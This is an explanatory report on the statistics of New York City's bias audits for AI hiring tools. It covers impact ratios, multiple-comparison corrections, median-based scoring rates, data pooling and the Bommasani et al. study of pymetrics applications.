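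The city's rules, like the Guidelines, calculate the ratio from the rate at which people advance. This makes it a weak test of tools that let most people through. If every group's selection rate is at least 80%, no ratio can fall below 0.8, however unequally the tool distributes its rejections. The ratio is much more sensitive at low selection rates. When the top group's rate is 5%, any group more than one percentage point behind falls below four-fifths. An employer could therefore improve its ratios by lowering the tool's cutoff and rejecting more people at later stages of hiring, which the audit doesn't examine.

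The agencies did not treat a high pass ratio as conclusive. In another of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

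A federal appeals court faced a similar pattern in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about hair drug tests for police officers. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The court held that a statistically significant difference was enough to show disparate impact at the first stage of the case, and did not require the officers to show that the difference was also large in practical terms.

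An audit could avoid the ambiguity by also reporting the rejection rates. The auditor already has the numbers, and a reader of the city's selection tables can calculate them by subtracting each selection rate from 100%.

### Comparing every group with the highest

When an audit covers seven racial and ethnic groups, the auditor compares every group's rate with the highest, instead of comparing the lower of two rates with the higher. This pushes the ratios downward even when the tool treats everyone alike, because the highest observed rate is usually inflated by chance and the other groups' rates are divided by it.

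Suppose seven groups of 100 people all have a true selection rate of 50%. The highest observed rate will average about 57% by chance. The other six will average about 49%, so a typical impact ratio will be 0.86, and the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.76. At least one group will fall below four-fifths in roughly 70% of such audits. With only two groups, this would happen in about 11% of audits.

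A z-test does not remove the bias, because it assumes that the analyst chose the comparison before seeing the results. Among these seven identical groups, the z-statistic for the gap between the highest and the lowest exceeds 1.96 about 44% of the time, not 5%. A test designed for comparing extremes, such as Tukey's range test, would in effect raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.95 here.

Small groups make the problem worse, since their rates vary most and they are more likely to have the highest rate. In the city's "culture fit" example, the 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest rate, 75%. If the group of four had ranked highest alone, every other group's ratio would have depended on the scores of four people.

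One remedy is to choose the comparison group in advance, for example the largest group in the pool. Another is to compare each group with all other applicants combined, which gives a more stable rate. Neither can replace the required ratio, because the rules specify the group with the highest rate as the comparison. But the Department describes its requirements as minimums and lets auditors add explanation, so an auditor could report an alternative ratio in a second column.

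The highest-group method has the advantages of treating no group as the norm and giving the auditor no choice of comparison group. An auditor who could choose after seeing the rates could pick a group with a low rate, which would raise every other group's ratio.

### Many comparisons in one audit

A complete audit contains 20 comparisons, not counting the three ratios that are always 1.00. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. They aren't independent, since the same people appear in several of the tables, but the example shows why a single significant gap among 20 is weak evidence.

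The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It's strict, and it misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results that the analyst reports as significant. The auditor calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates are equal, and ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest rank *k* for which

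*p*-value at rank *k* ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*,

and reports the first *k* comparisons as significant.

For the city's résumé-screening model, the analysis compares 13 combinations of race and sex with white men. Only the comparisons for Black men (0.014) and Hispanic women (0.040) have p-values below 0.05. The procedure sets the threshold at 0.05/13 = 0.0038 for the smallest p-value and 0.0077 for the next. Neither p-value meets its threshold, nor do any of the larger ones, so the corrected analysis finds no significant difference between white men and any of the other groups.

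The correction also changes results on real data. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each of pymetrics's positions separately and counted a position as adverse if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant. The correction reduced the share of positions adverse to Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and the share adverse to Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Most of the adverse results for Hispanic applicants could therefore have been due to chance, but more than half of those for Black applicants remained.

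The result of a correction also depends on which comparisons the auditor counts. The gap between Black and white applicants in the city's model has a p-value of 0.0087, which would be strong evidence if it were the only comparison. It is the smallest p-value of the six in the race table, so correcting for those six lowers its threshold to 0.0083, and it is slightly too high to pass. If the auditor corrected for all 20 comparisons in the audit, the threshold would be 0.0025. An employer that wanted a clean report could therefore ask for as many comparisons as possible and insist on correcting for all of them.

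Whether to use corrected or uncorrected results therefore depends on who is using them. A researcher who surveys hundreds of positions needs to correct for multiple comparisons, or the list of adverse ones will contain many false alarms. An applicant who suspected one tool of disadvantaging Black candidates before seeing any data has only one comparison to test, so no correction is needed. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that uncorrected results may be equally relevant for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

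### Groups under 2% of the data

Splitting applicants by both race and sex produces some very small groups. The federal agencies did not require this split. They reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup, although an employer that seemed to exclude a subgroup could still attract suspicion. This reasoning fails if, for example, a tool advances 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants then all have a rate of 50%, so the separate tables for race and sex both show ratios of 1.00. The ratio of 0.67 appears only in the combined table.

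New York's combined table would show this, but the city also lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category below 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares that threshold with census figures for the city. Both authors work at Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits. Of the 14 combinations of race and sex, six fall below 2% of the population: men and women who are Native American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. In the census figures, these groups total about 253,000 New Yorkers, nearly all of them multiracial. An employer's applicants will differ from the city's population, but in a pool that resembled it, only Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people would be guaranteed ratios in the combined table.

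Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the exemption because it can exclude the people the law is supposed to protect. Auditors justify using it by saying that such groups are too small for meaningful statistics, but the threshold is based on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. The "culture fit" sample has 168 people, so four people make up more than 2% of it. The auditor must report a ratio for the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, although a reader can learn almost nothing from it. A vendor with a million records could leave out a group of 19,000, although if that group's ratio were 0.90, its interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.91.

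The exemption therefore gives the most latitude to vendors with the most data, whose estimates for small groups are the most precise. A minimum number of people would make more sense. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Thirty is still a small sample, and the threshold excludes positions whose applicants mostly declined to answer, but unlike a percentage, it doesn't become harder to meet as the dataset grows.

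The summary must still give each exempted group's rate, so if the auditor follows the rule, a careful reader can divide that rate by the highest one to get the missing ratio. However, the exemption does keep a low ratio out of the column that most people look at.

### A single ratio or an interval

The best argument for publishing only a ratio is that almost anyone can read and check it. An applicant can see that one group advanced at 84% of another's rate without knowing what a standard error is. Two auditors with the same counts will get the same ratio, but they could reach opposite conclusions about statistical significance if they chose different tests, corrections or significance levels.

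The ratio is also useful because, as the federal agencies pointed out, most employers select too few people for significance tests. If the law covered only statistically significant gaps, small employers would almost never have to explain theirs, and larger ones could avoid doing so by dividing their data into small parts. According to the EEOC's 1979 answers, the agencies normally used the four-fifths rule alone and added a significance test when an employer had made a large number of selections.

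A software vendor may have hundreds of thousands of records, enough to show that an impact ratio of 0.90 reflects a real difference even though it passes the four-fifths rule. But in a huge sample, trivial gaps can also be statistically significant. With a million people in each group, selection rates of 50.0% and 49.8% give a *z* of about 2.8 and an impact ratio of 0.996.

Courts have not settled on one method. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance an unlikely explanation, and lower courts have used that standard in employment cases. Other courts rely on the four-fifths rule, which often gives the opposite answer. Some courts also ask whether a statistically significant gap is large enough to matter. According to Mitratech, which sells compliance software, courts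 have extended the agencies' one-person example by asking how many more members of the disadvantaged group the employer would have had to select for the gap to lose its statistical significance. If the number is small, they may disregard the gap, although courts differ on how small it has to be.

Bommasani and colleagues required both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. This removes many false alarms, but it also excludes cases like the one with 10,000 people in each group, which the Guidelines would allow an agency to pursue. Software developers have often used only the ratio. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the ratio's spread through algorithmic fairness toolkits, where its meaning as a metric conflicts with the legal meaning of the terms used for it. A programmer who sees 0.81 in such a toolkit may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model is legally safe.

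The federal benchmark may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. New York's audits could continue unchanged, because the city's rules contain the formula and never set 0.8 as a passing mark. But without an official federal threshold, readers would have more need for another way to interpret a ratio.

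The most useful addition would be a confidence interval for the impact ratio. Readers would still have a ratio they can easily understand, and they would also see how far to trust it. Auditors already have the counts they need, and the city could specify the formula to leave them little to argue about. Reporting the shortfall would also help, since "32 fewer Black applicants advanced" is easier to grasp than a ratio of 0.84.

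Employers should not be allowed to dismiss a ratio just because its interval includes 1. The interval for the 17 Native American women runs from 0.44 to 1.40, so the data are compatible with a fair tool and also with one that advances these women at half the rate of white men. An employer could accurately describe that result as "no significant evidence of bias", but the audit included too few of these women to detect bias reliably.

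## Auditing tools that give scores

An auditor can calculate a selection rate only if the tool, or someone using it, has selected people. Many hiring tools only score every applicant, perhaps from 0 to 100, or rank applicants from best match to worst, and recruiters decide how far down the list to go. The auditor of such a tool needs either a way to compare the scores directly or a cutoff that turns them into passes and failures.

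### From average scores to the median

In its first draft, in September 2022, the Department defined a group's impact ratio as its average score divided by the average of the highest-scoring group. If men averaged 50 and women 44, the women's ratio would be 0.88.

The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, objected that this ratio ignores how widely scores vary. In its letter, published in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2022), the Institute compared three tools with the same averages but different standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average). It suggested using the *d*-statistic, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below adds the ratio under the rule the Department later adopted, assuming bell-shaped (normal) scores and two groups of equal size.

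| Averages | Standard deviation | Ratio of averages | *d*-statistic | Ratio under the adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 44 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 50 and 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50 and 44 | 6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With the third tool, about 69% of the higher-scoring group and 31% of the lower-scoring group score above the overall median of 47, yet the ratio of the groups' averages is the same as for the first tool. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If a vendor added 50 points to every score, the averages would be 100 and 94 and the ratio would rise to 0.94, although no applicant's rank would change.

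The Department dropped the measure that December. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) explained only that issues raised in the comments had led to the revisions. The Department introduced the scoring rate instead of adopting the *d*-statistic. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

In the city's "culture fit" example, 50 of the 92 men and 34 of the 76 women score above the median, so the scoring rates are 54.3% and 44.7% and the women's impact ratio is 0.82. This is in effect the ordinary impact ratio that would result if the employer advanced the top half of applicants. Adding the same number of points to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio, because it depends only on the order of applicants.

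Tools with few possible scores can still be a problem because many applicants can tie at the median. Suppose a tool rates 100 applicants from one to five stars, and 20 get fewer than three, 60 get exactly three and 20 get more. The median is three stars, and only 20 people score above it, so the audit compares the share of each group in the top 20%. If the rule counted people at or above the median, the audit would compare the share of each group in the top 80%.

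The second draft's example gave scoring rates without the number of applicants each rate was based on. BABL AI (2023), an audit firm, asked the Department to add those numbers. The final rule includes them, so readers can see that some of the rates are based on only four people.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

A more serious weakness of the scoring rate is that it compares how often each group scores above the median, but few employers with many applicants advance half of them. Oswald (2023), an organizational psychologist at Rice University, told the Department that the measure was "unorthodox and (at best) indirect" and did not account for how each group's scores are distributed.

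Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with an average of 0. The standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A model could produce this pattern if its data were less informative about group B, which would keep its predictions for that group closer to the average. Half of each group scores above 0, the median of the whole sample, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00.

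Now suppose the employer interviews the top 10% of all applicants. The share of each group above a cutoff *c* is

A: 1 − Φ(*c*), and B: 1 − Φ(*c*/0.8),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The two shares must average 10%, which happens when *c* is about 1.15. That cutoff is 1.15 standard deviations above the average for group A but 1.15/0.8 = 1.44 for group B. About 12.5% of A and 7.5% of B pass, and B's impact ratio is 7.5/12.5 = 0.60.

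The table repeats the calculation for other cutoffs, with 10,000 people in each group.

| Share of all applicants interviewed | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Impact ratio of the group behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,751 | 9,249 | 0.95 (A) |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2,738 | 2,262 | 0.83 (B) |
| 10% | 1,249 | 751 | 0.60 (B) |
| 5% | 685 | 315 | 0.46 (B) |
| 1% | 162 | 38 | 0.23 (B) |

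Two employers could post the same audit, with a ratio of 1.00, and still favor different groups. An employer that rejects only the lowest-scoring 10% of applicants slightly favors group B, while one that interviews only the top 1% takes more than four people from group A for each one from group B.

### The analysis by Filippi and colleagues

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested both of the Department's measures on simulated and real scores. All four authors worked for Holistic AI, which audits AI systems and had criticized both measures in comments to the Department. An audit firm may gain business if the law requires more complicated statistics. But anyone with a spreadsheet can check the simulated examples, which don't depend on the firm's data.

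They simulated three pairs of groups:

- Both groups are normal with an average of 50, but one has a standard deviation of 10 − δ and the other 10 + δ, with δ running from 0 to 9. The example above is a mild version of this.
- One group clusters around 50, while half of the other clusters around 20 and half around 80. A high cutoff selects almost only the second group, and a low one rejects almost only the second group.
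- Both groups have a lower cluster around 30, but the upper cluster is around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. When these upper clusters are narrow, an employer that advances the top quarter takes almost nobody from the first group.

In the first two pairs, the ratio of averages and the ratio at the median are both exactly 1, no matter how far apart the distributions are. In the third pair, both are close to 1. Averages don't measure how spread out each group's scores are, and the ratio at the median compares the groups at only one cutoff.

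The real scores came from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to rate candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who scored at least 50. Filippi and colleagues had the scores, sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. For each model they compared groups by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons, and checked whether the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's own cutoff fell on the same side of 0.8 for every group. They did in 16. The other four all concerned ethnicity:

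| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The two ratios for model 1 differ by less than 0.02, which is trivial. For model 2, the median makes the tool look worse than it was in use. Models 3 and 5 support the criticism best, because an audit at the median would have put the group well above four-fifths when the company's actual cutoff put it below. The ratio of averages was above 0.8 for every group in all four comparisons.

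Based on these results, the scoring rate looks like a fair approximation for this company, which used a cutoff in the middle of its scale. The results provide little evidence about employers that take only the top few percent, where the simulated ratios diverge most.

Filippi and colleagues proposed two measures that use every cutoff. Let *R*(*p*) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of all applicants. The first measure is the average of this ratio,

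∫ *R*(*p*) *w*(*p*) d*p*, for *p* from 0 to 1,

where the weights *w*(*p*) reflect how likely each cutoff is. The authors gave all cutoffs equal weight. The second measure is the share of cutoffs, weighted in the same way, at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under model 3, the average ratio was 0.74, and the ratio reached 0.8 at only 33% of cutoffs.

Weighting all cutoffs equally can hide the problem the measures were designed to find. In the example with groups A and B, the average for group B is about 0.88, which would pass the benchmark of 0.8 that the paper tentatively suggests. Group B has the higher pass rate whenever the employer advances more than half of the applicants, so its ratio is 1 for half of the range. If the auditor considers only cutoffs that advance between 5% and 20% of applicants, the average falls to about 0.64. The paper acknowledges that better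 weights could greatly improve the measures, and that an auditor who knows the actual cutoff should calculate the ratio at that cutoff.

### Why the auditor may not know the cutoff

Employers choose cutoffs to suit their vacancies. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP it received about 29 applications for each position. If it interviewed three people per job, it would interview roughly 10% of its applicants. An employer struggling to fill night shifts might interview nearly everyone. Some recruiters have no fixed cutoff and work down the list until they have enough candidates, so the lowest score that gets an interview changes with every vacancy.

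A vendor that commissions one audit for all its customers can't reduce their practices to a single cutoff, and it can't know what future customers will do. It may not even see its customers' decisions. In the published audit of its plagiarism detector, HackerRank says that customers review its report and decide whether a candidate moves forward. Using the median score as the cutoff lets the auditor proceed without this information, which is probably its main practical appeal. It also prevents a vendor from choosing a flattering cutoff after seeing the results.

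Several commenters wanted the audit to reflect actual use. *Written Comments from Merve Hickok* (2023) asked the Department to include the limitations of employers' and vendors' decisions, such as cutoffs, in the audit criteria. The New York Civil Liberties Union proposed that an employer's cutoff match the audited one as closely as possible, and that the employer publish and explain any difference. The final rules require neither.

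To audit at the cutoff in use, the auditor would need the score, race and sex of every applicant, including rejected ones, and a record of the cutoff for each vacancy and when it changed. The vendor often has the scores and the employer has the rest, so they would have to share data.

If there was no fixed cutoff, the auditor could count the people who advanced, but that would measure the recruiters' choices as well as the tool's scores. Parity, a company that sells auditing tools, warned the Department that a hiring manager keen on diversity can cancel out a discriminatory algorithm and a biased manager can do the reverse. An auditor could separate the tool's effect from the recruiter's by reporting one ratio for everyone the tool ranked high enough to be considered and another for those the recruiter then chose.

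A high cutoff also leaves fewer people to count. With 200 applicants in each group, the top-10% example gives 25 people from A and 15 from B, and the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.33 to 1.10. At the median, 100 people from each group pass, and the interval is 0.82 to 1.22. The scoring rate is therefore more precise, but it is based on a cutoff that the employer may never use.

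### Other ways to compare scores and rankings

The table applies several measures to group B in the example above.

| Measure | Result for B | What it detects | How easily a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the median | 1.00 | Unequal chances of reaching the top half | Easily |
| *d*-statistic | 0 | Different averages | With some knowledge of standard deviations |
| Ratios for the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% | 1.00, 0.83, 0.60, 0.46 | Unequal chances at each of those cutoffs | Easily, though there are more numbers |
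| Average ratio over all cutoffs | 0.88 | Differences anywhere, diluted by cutoffs nobody uses | It looks familiar but describes no actual decision |
| Share of cutoffs with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.77 | How often the ratio is low | Readers could mistake it for an impact ratio |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.05 | The largest gap in pass rates at any cutoff | With difficulty |

The *d*-statistic that employers recommended misses the disparity because the two averages are equal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which Filippi and colleagues also discuss, does detect it. To compute it, an auditor finds the share of each group below every possible score and reports the largest difference between the two groups' shares. Here it is 5.4 percentage points, at a score of about 0.89, which is a lot when only one applicant in ten gets an interview. However, an auditor can't tell from the distance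 alone where the gap is or which group it affects.

None of these measures accounts for the order of candidates within a shortlist, which matters if recruiters read from the top and lose interest. Ranking measures give each position a weight that falls with rank, then compare the groups' total or average weights. Suppose a tool ranks four people in the order A, B, B, A. One member of each group is in the top half, so the scoring rates are equal. But with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the two members of A receive a total of 1.25 and those of B receive 0.83, a ratio of 0.67. The result depends heavily on the weights. Choosing them well would require evidence of how far recruiters read, such as logs of which profiles they opened, and a job seeker would struggle to judge the auditor's choice.

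For a published summary, ratios at several cutoffs seem the best compromise. The auditor can calculate them from the same scores as the scoring rate, without asking any employer for its cutoff. Readers need to understand only one kind of figure, and an employer that interviews about a tenth of its applicants can look at the ratio for the top 10%. But using four cutoffs would turn the 20 comparisons in a full audit into 80, many based on very few people, so the ratios at the highest cutoffs would need uncertainty intervals beside them.

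## Choosing the data: one job, one employer or everything pooled

An auditor comparing selection rates or scores has to decide whether to count applications for one job, for all of an employer's jobs, or for jobs at every employer that uses the tool. The same software can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on that choice, and Local Law 144 leaves much of that choice to the employer, the vendor and the auditor.

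### What the law allows

Under DCWP's final rule, an audit should normally use historical data, which can come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records. The rule works through three cases, which come to this:

| The employer's own records | Audit of its own data | Pooled audit | Audit of test data |
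|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it has never used the tool | Impossible | Allowed | Allowed |
| Some, but too few | Not sufficient | Allowed if it contributes its records | Allowed |
| Enough | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its records | Not allowed |

The first two rows are surprisingly permissive about test data. The rule's example is an employment agency that has used a tool for six months and has too few records for an audit of its own. The agency can join a pooled audit or use test data, and neither option takes priority under the rule. It could therefore use test data made up of invented applicants even if the vendor had records of a million real applicants from other customers.

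In comments that DCWP published, the Institute for Workplace Equality, the employers' association, asked whether an employer with plenty of its own data could still rely on a vendor's pooled dataset. The final rule allows this, as the last row shows. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the city to make test data the default whenever a vendor commissions the audit. It argued that several organizations may hold the historical records, that sharing them raises privacy concerns, and that competitors could use them to build rival tools. The city kept historical data as the default.

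According to DCWP's FAQ, the employers in a pool don't need to have hired for the same type of position, so an auditor can merge applications from warehouse workers and financial analysts. The law also sets no time period or region for the data, although the summary should explain any limit the auditor imposed.

The rule also sets no minimum share of a pooled dataset that must come from the employer posting the audit. Suppose an employer's tool selects 250 of 500 men and 175 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor's other customers have 49,500 applicants of each sex, and the tool selects 24,750 of the men and 24,500 of the women. In the pooled data, the women's ratio is 0.99. The employer has enough data to know that its own ratio is poor (*z* is about 4.8), but it can comply with the law by giving its records to the auditor and posting the 0.99.

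### How pooling hides differences

When data from different jobs are pooled, opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and each job attracts 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. For job 1 the tool selects 40% of A and 60% of B, and for job 2 it selects 60% of A and 40% of B. The impact ratio is 0.67 in each job, and with gaps this large in groups this size, chance is not a credible explanation. But the tool selects 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants in each group overall, so the pooled ratio is 1.00. A member of group A who wants job 1 gains nothing from the tool's preference for group A in job 2.

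Pooling can also mislead when the gaps all run the same way, or when there are none. A group's pooled selection rate is

Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, summed over the jobs *j*,

where *s*ⱼ is the share of the group's applicants for job *j* whom the tool selects, and *w*ⱼ is the share of the group's applications that go to that job. If the groups tend to apply for different jobs, their weights differ, and the pooled ratio depends partly on who applied where. The table adds two more made-up cases to the first.

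| Case | Job 1, selected from A and B | Job 2, selected from A and B | B's rate divided by A's, by job | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite gaps | 400 of 1,000; 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000; 400 of 1,000 | 1.50 and 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B behind in both jobs | 160 of 200; 300 of 500 | 240 of 800; 100 of 500 | 0.75 and 0.67 | 1.00 |
| No gap in either job | 640 of 800; 160 of 200 | 40 of 200; 160 of 800 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.47 |

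In the middle case, group B does worse in both jobs, but half of its applicants chose job 1, which is easier to get, while most of group A chose job 2. The two effects happen to cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. In the last case, the tool treats the groups identically, and the ratio is 0.47 only because most of group B applied for the job with the higher rejection rate. Pooling can therefore make a vendor's results look worse as well as better.

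### Four million applications, position by position

The best evidence on how much pooling hides in practice comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who analyzed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applicants and supplied the data. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

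Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of applications scored above 0.5. Because the models differ between roles, a pooled audit of the tool would average the results of hundreds of models.

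Researchers from pymetrics had already published selection rates for all positions together and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately. The table counts a position as adverse only if it was still adverse after correction for multiple tests.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
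|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio of pooled rates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse positions | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Group's applications to adverse positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) | 2,063 (2.0%) | 5,232 (1.1%) |
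| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

The ratios in the second row are each group's pooled rate divided by the white rate. The paper's tables also list "aggregate" ratios of 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.87 for Asian applicants, which the paper describes as averages across positions. These must be calculated differently, because white applicants have the highest pooled rate and would otherwise have a ratio of 1, not 0.96. Both sets of ratios are above 0.8 for every group.

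Adverse positions were about a tenth of those analyzed for Black applicants but received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, an average of nearly 500 each. A count of positions therefore understates how often Black applicants encountered adverse ones. The difference arises partly because a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with many applicants.

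Some of these results could be false alarms, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate at that position, which exaggerates gaps when numbers are small. But small numbers probably don't explain most of the results for Black applicants. There were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants, with data for nearly as many positions, so small numbers should have produced about as many false alarms for them. Only six positions were adverse to Hispanic applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants.

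*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes co-author Sarah Bana, who gives the example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, and says the researchers found roughly this pattern. The published figures, however, suggest that pooling mostly diluted the gaps in the adverse positions by averaging them with several hundred positions where the gap was smaller. If large gaps in favor of Black or Asian applicants had offset the others, many positions should have been adverse to white applicants, but only four were.

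Combining only similar jobs didn't solve the problem. When the researchers grouped positions by broad occupation, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81 in computer and mathematical jobs, even though 17% of those positions showed adverse impact. In sales, the ratio was 0.94, and 3% of positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only group with ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants. It had only eight positions with enough data on Black applicants and ten with enough on Asian applicants.

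Differences between men and women were much smaller. Seventeen positions, or 1.8%, were adverse to women, and one was adverse to men. In the analysis by race and sex together, positions adverse to Black women received 44% of all applications from Black women. That analysis compares more and smaller groups, so chance can affect its results more than it affects the results by race alone.

These gaps arose even though pymetrics (2023) says it removes bias from every algorithm before use. In an earlier study that the company funded, researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Gaps can still arise because a model can select equal shares of each group in the vendor's test data but unequal shares of the people who later apply for a particular job. The company gives this as its reason for checking models again after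 deployment.

The study has several limits:

- About 60% of applicants have no race on record. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, since they missed affected applicants and had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 people who reported their race. The people who did report it may also differ from those who didn't.
- The cutoff of 0.5 is a simplification that pymetrics recommended. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead, and the researchers couldn't see whom employers finally hired.
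- Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none. The most common city was London. The study applies a US standard to a largely international pool.
- The data end in 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, and cover one vendor's games. Résumé screeners might behave differently.

The researchers also had no measure of how well the scores predicted job performance, so they can't say whether any employer broke the law. Their argument against pooling doesn't depend on that, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, whereas the city's own example appears to merge applicants across positions and employers.

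### Rejected by every employer

Pooled records could show whether the same people are rejected wherever they apply, which no impact ratio measures. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one bad result counted in every application the person made during that time. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score twice, probably without knowing it.

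Few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers, so the main analysis covers people who applied to several positions, usually screened by different models. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's more careful baseline uses each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people, while the 10% is about 3,600.

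To judge whether the vendor is responsible for the excess, the researchers compared their data with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were consistent with each company deciding independently. The comparison is weaker evidence of the vendor's responsibility than it appears, because the economists designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate would collect many rejections even from employers that decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection.

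They also tested whether applying elsewhere would have helped. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939. Each of them would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but nobody applies for every job. When the simulation used only models that shared applicants with the models each person had actually faced, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

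New York's audits would not detect any of this, because the required tables don't link one person's applications. Only a vendor, or someone with access to its records, can link them. This is a good reason to collect data from many employers, even if the auditor then calculates the ratios job by job.

### The case for pooling

ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, told the Department that separate audits for every employer would duplicate work and burden small and medium-sized businesses. ADP had an interest in cheaper audits for its customers, but there is also a statistical case for pooling data across employers. A company that fills five jobs a year may have 60 applicants, too few for an auditor to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points. Without pooling, small employers would have to use test data or accept audits that could detect only very large gaps.

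Even large employers can have too little data on individual jobs. At least half of the employers in the pymetrics data had annual revenue above $5 billion, and their positions averaged about 2,400 applications. But only 44% of positions had enough data for the analysis of Black applicants, partly because many applicants hadn't reported their race.

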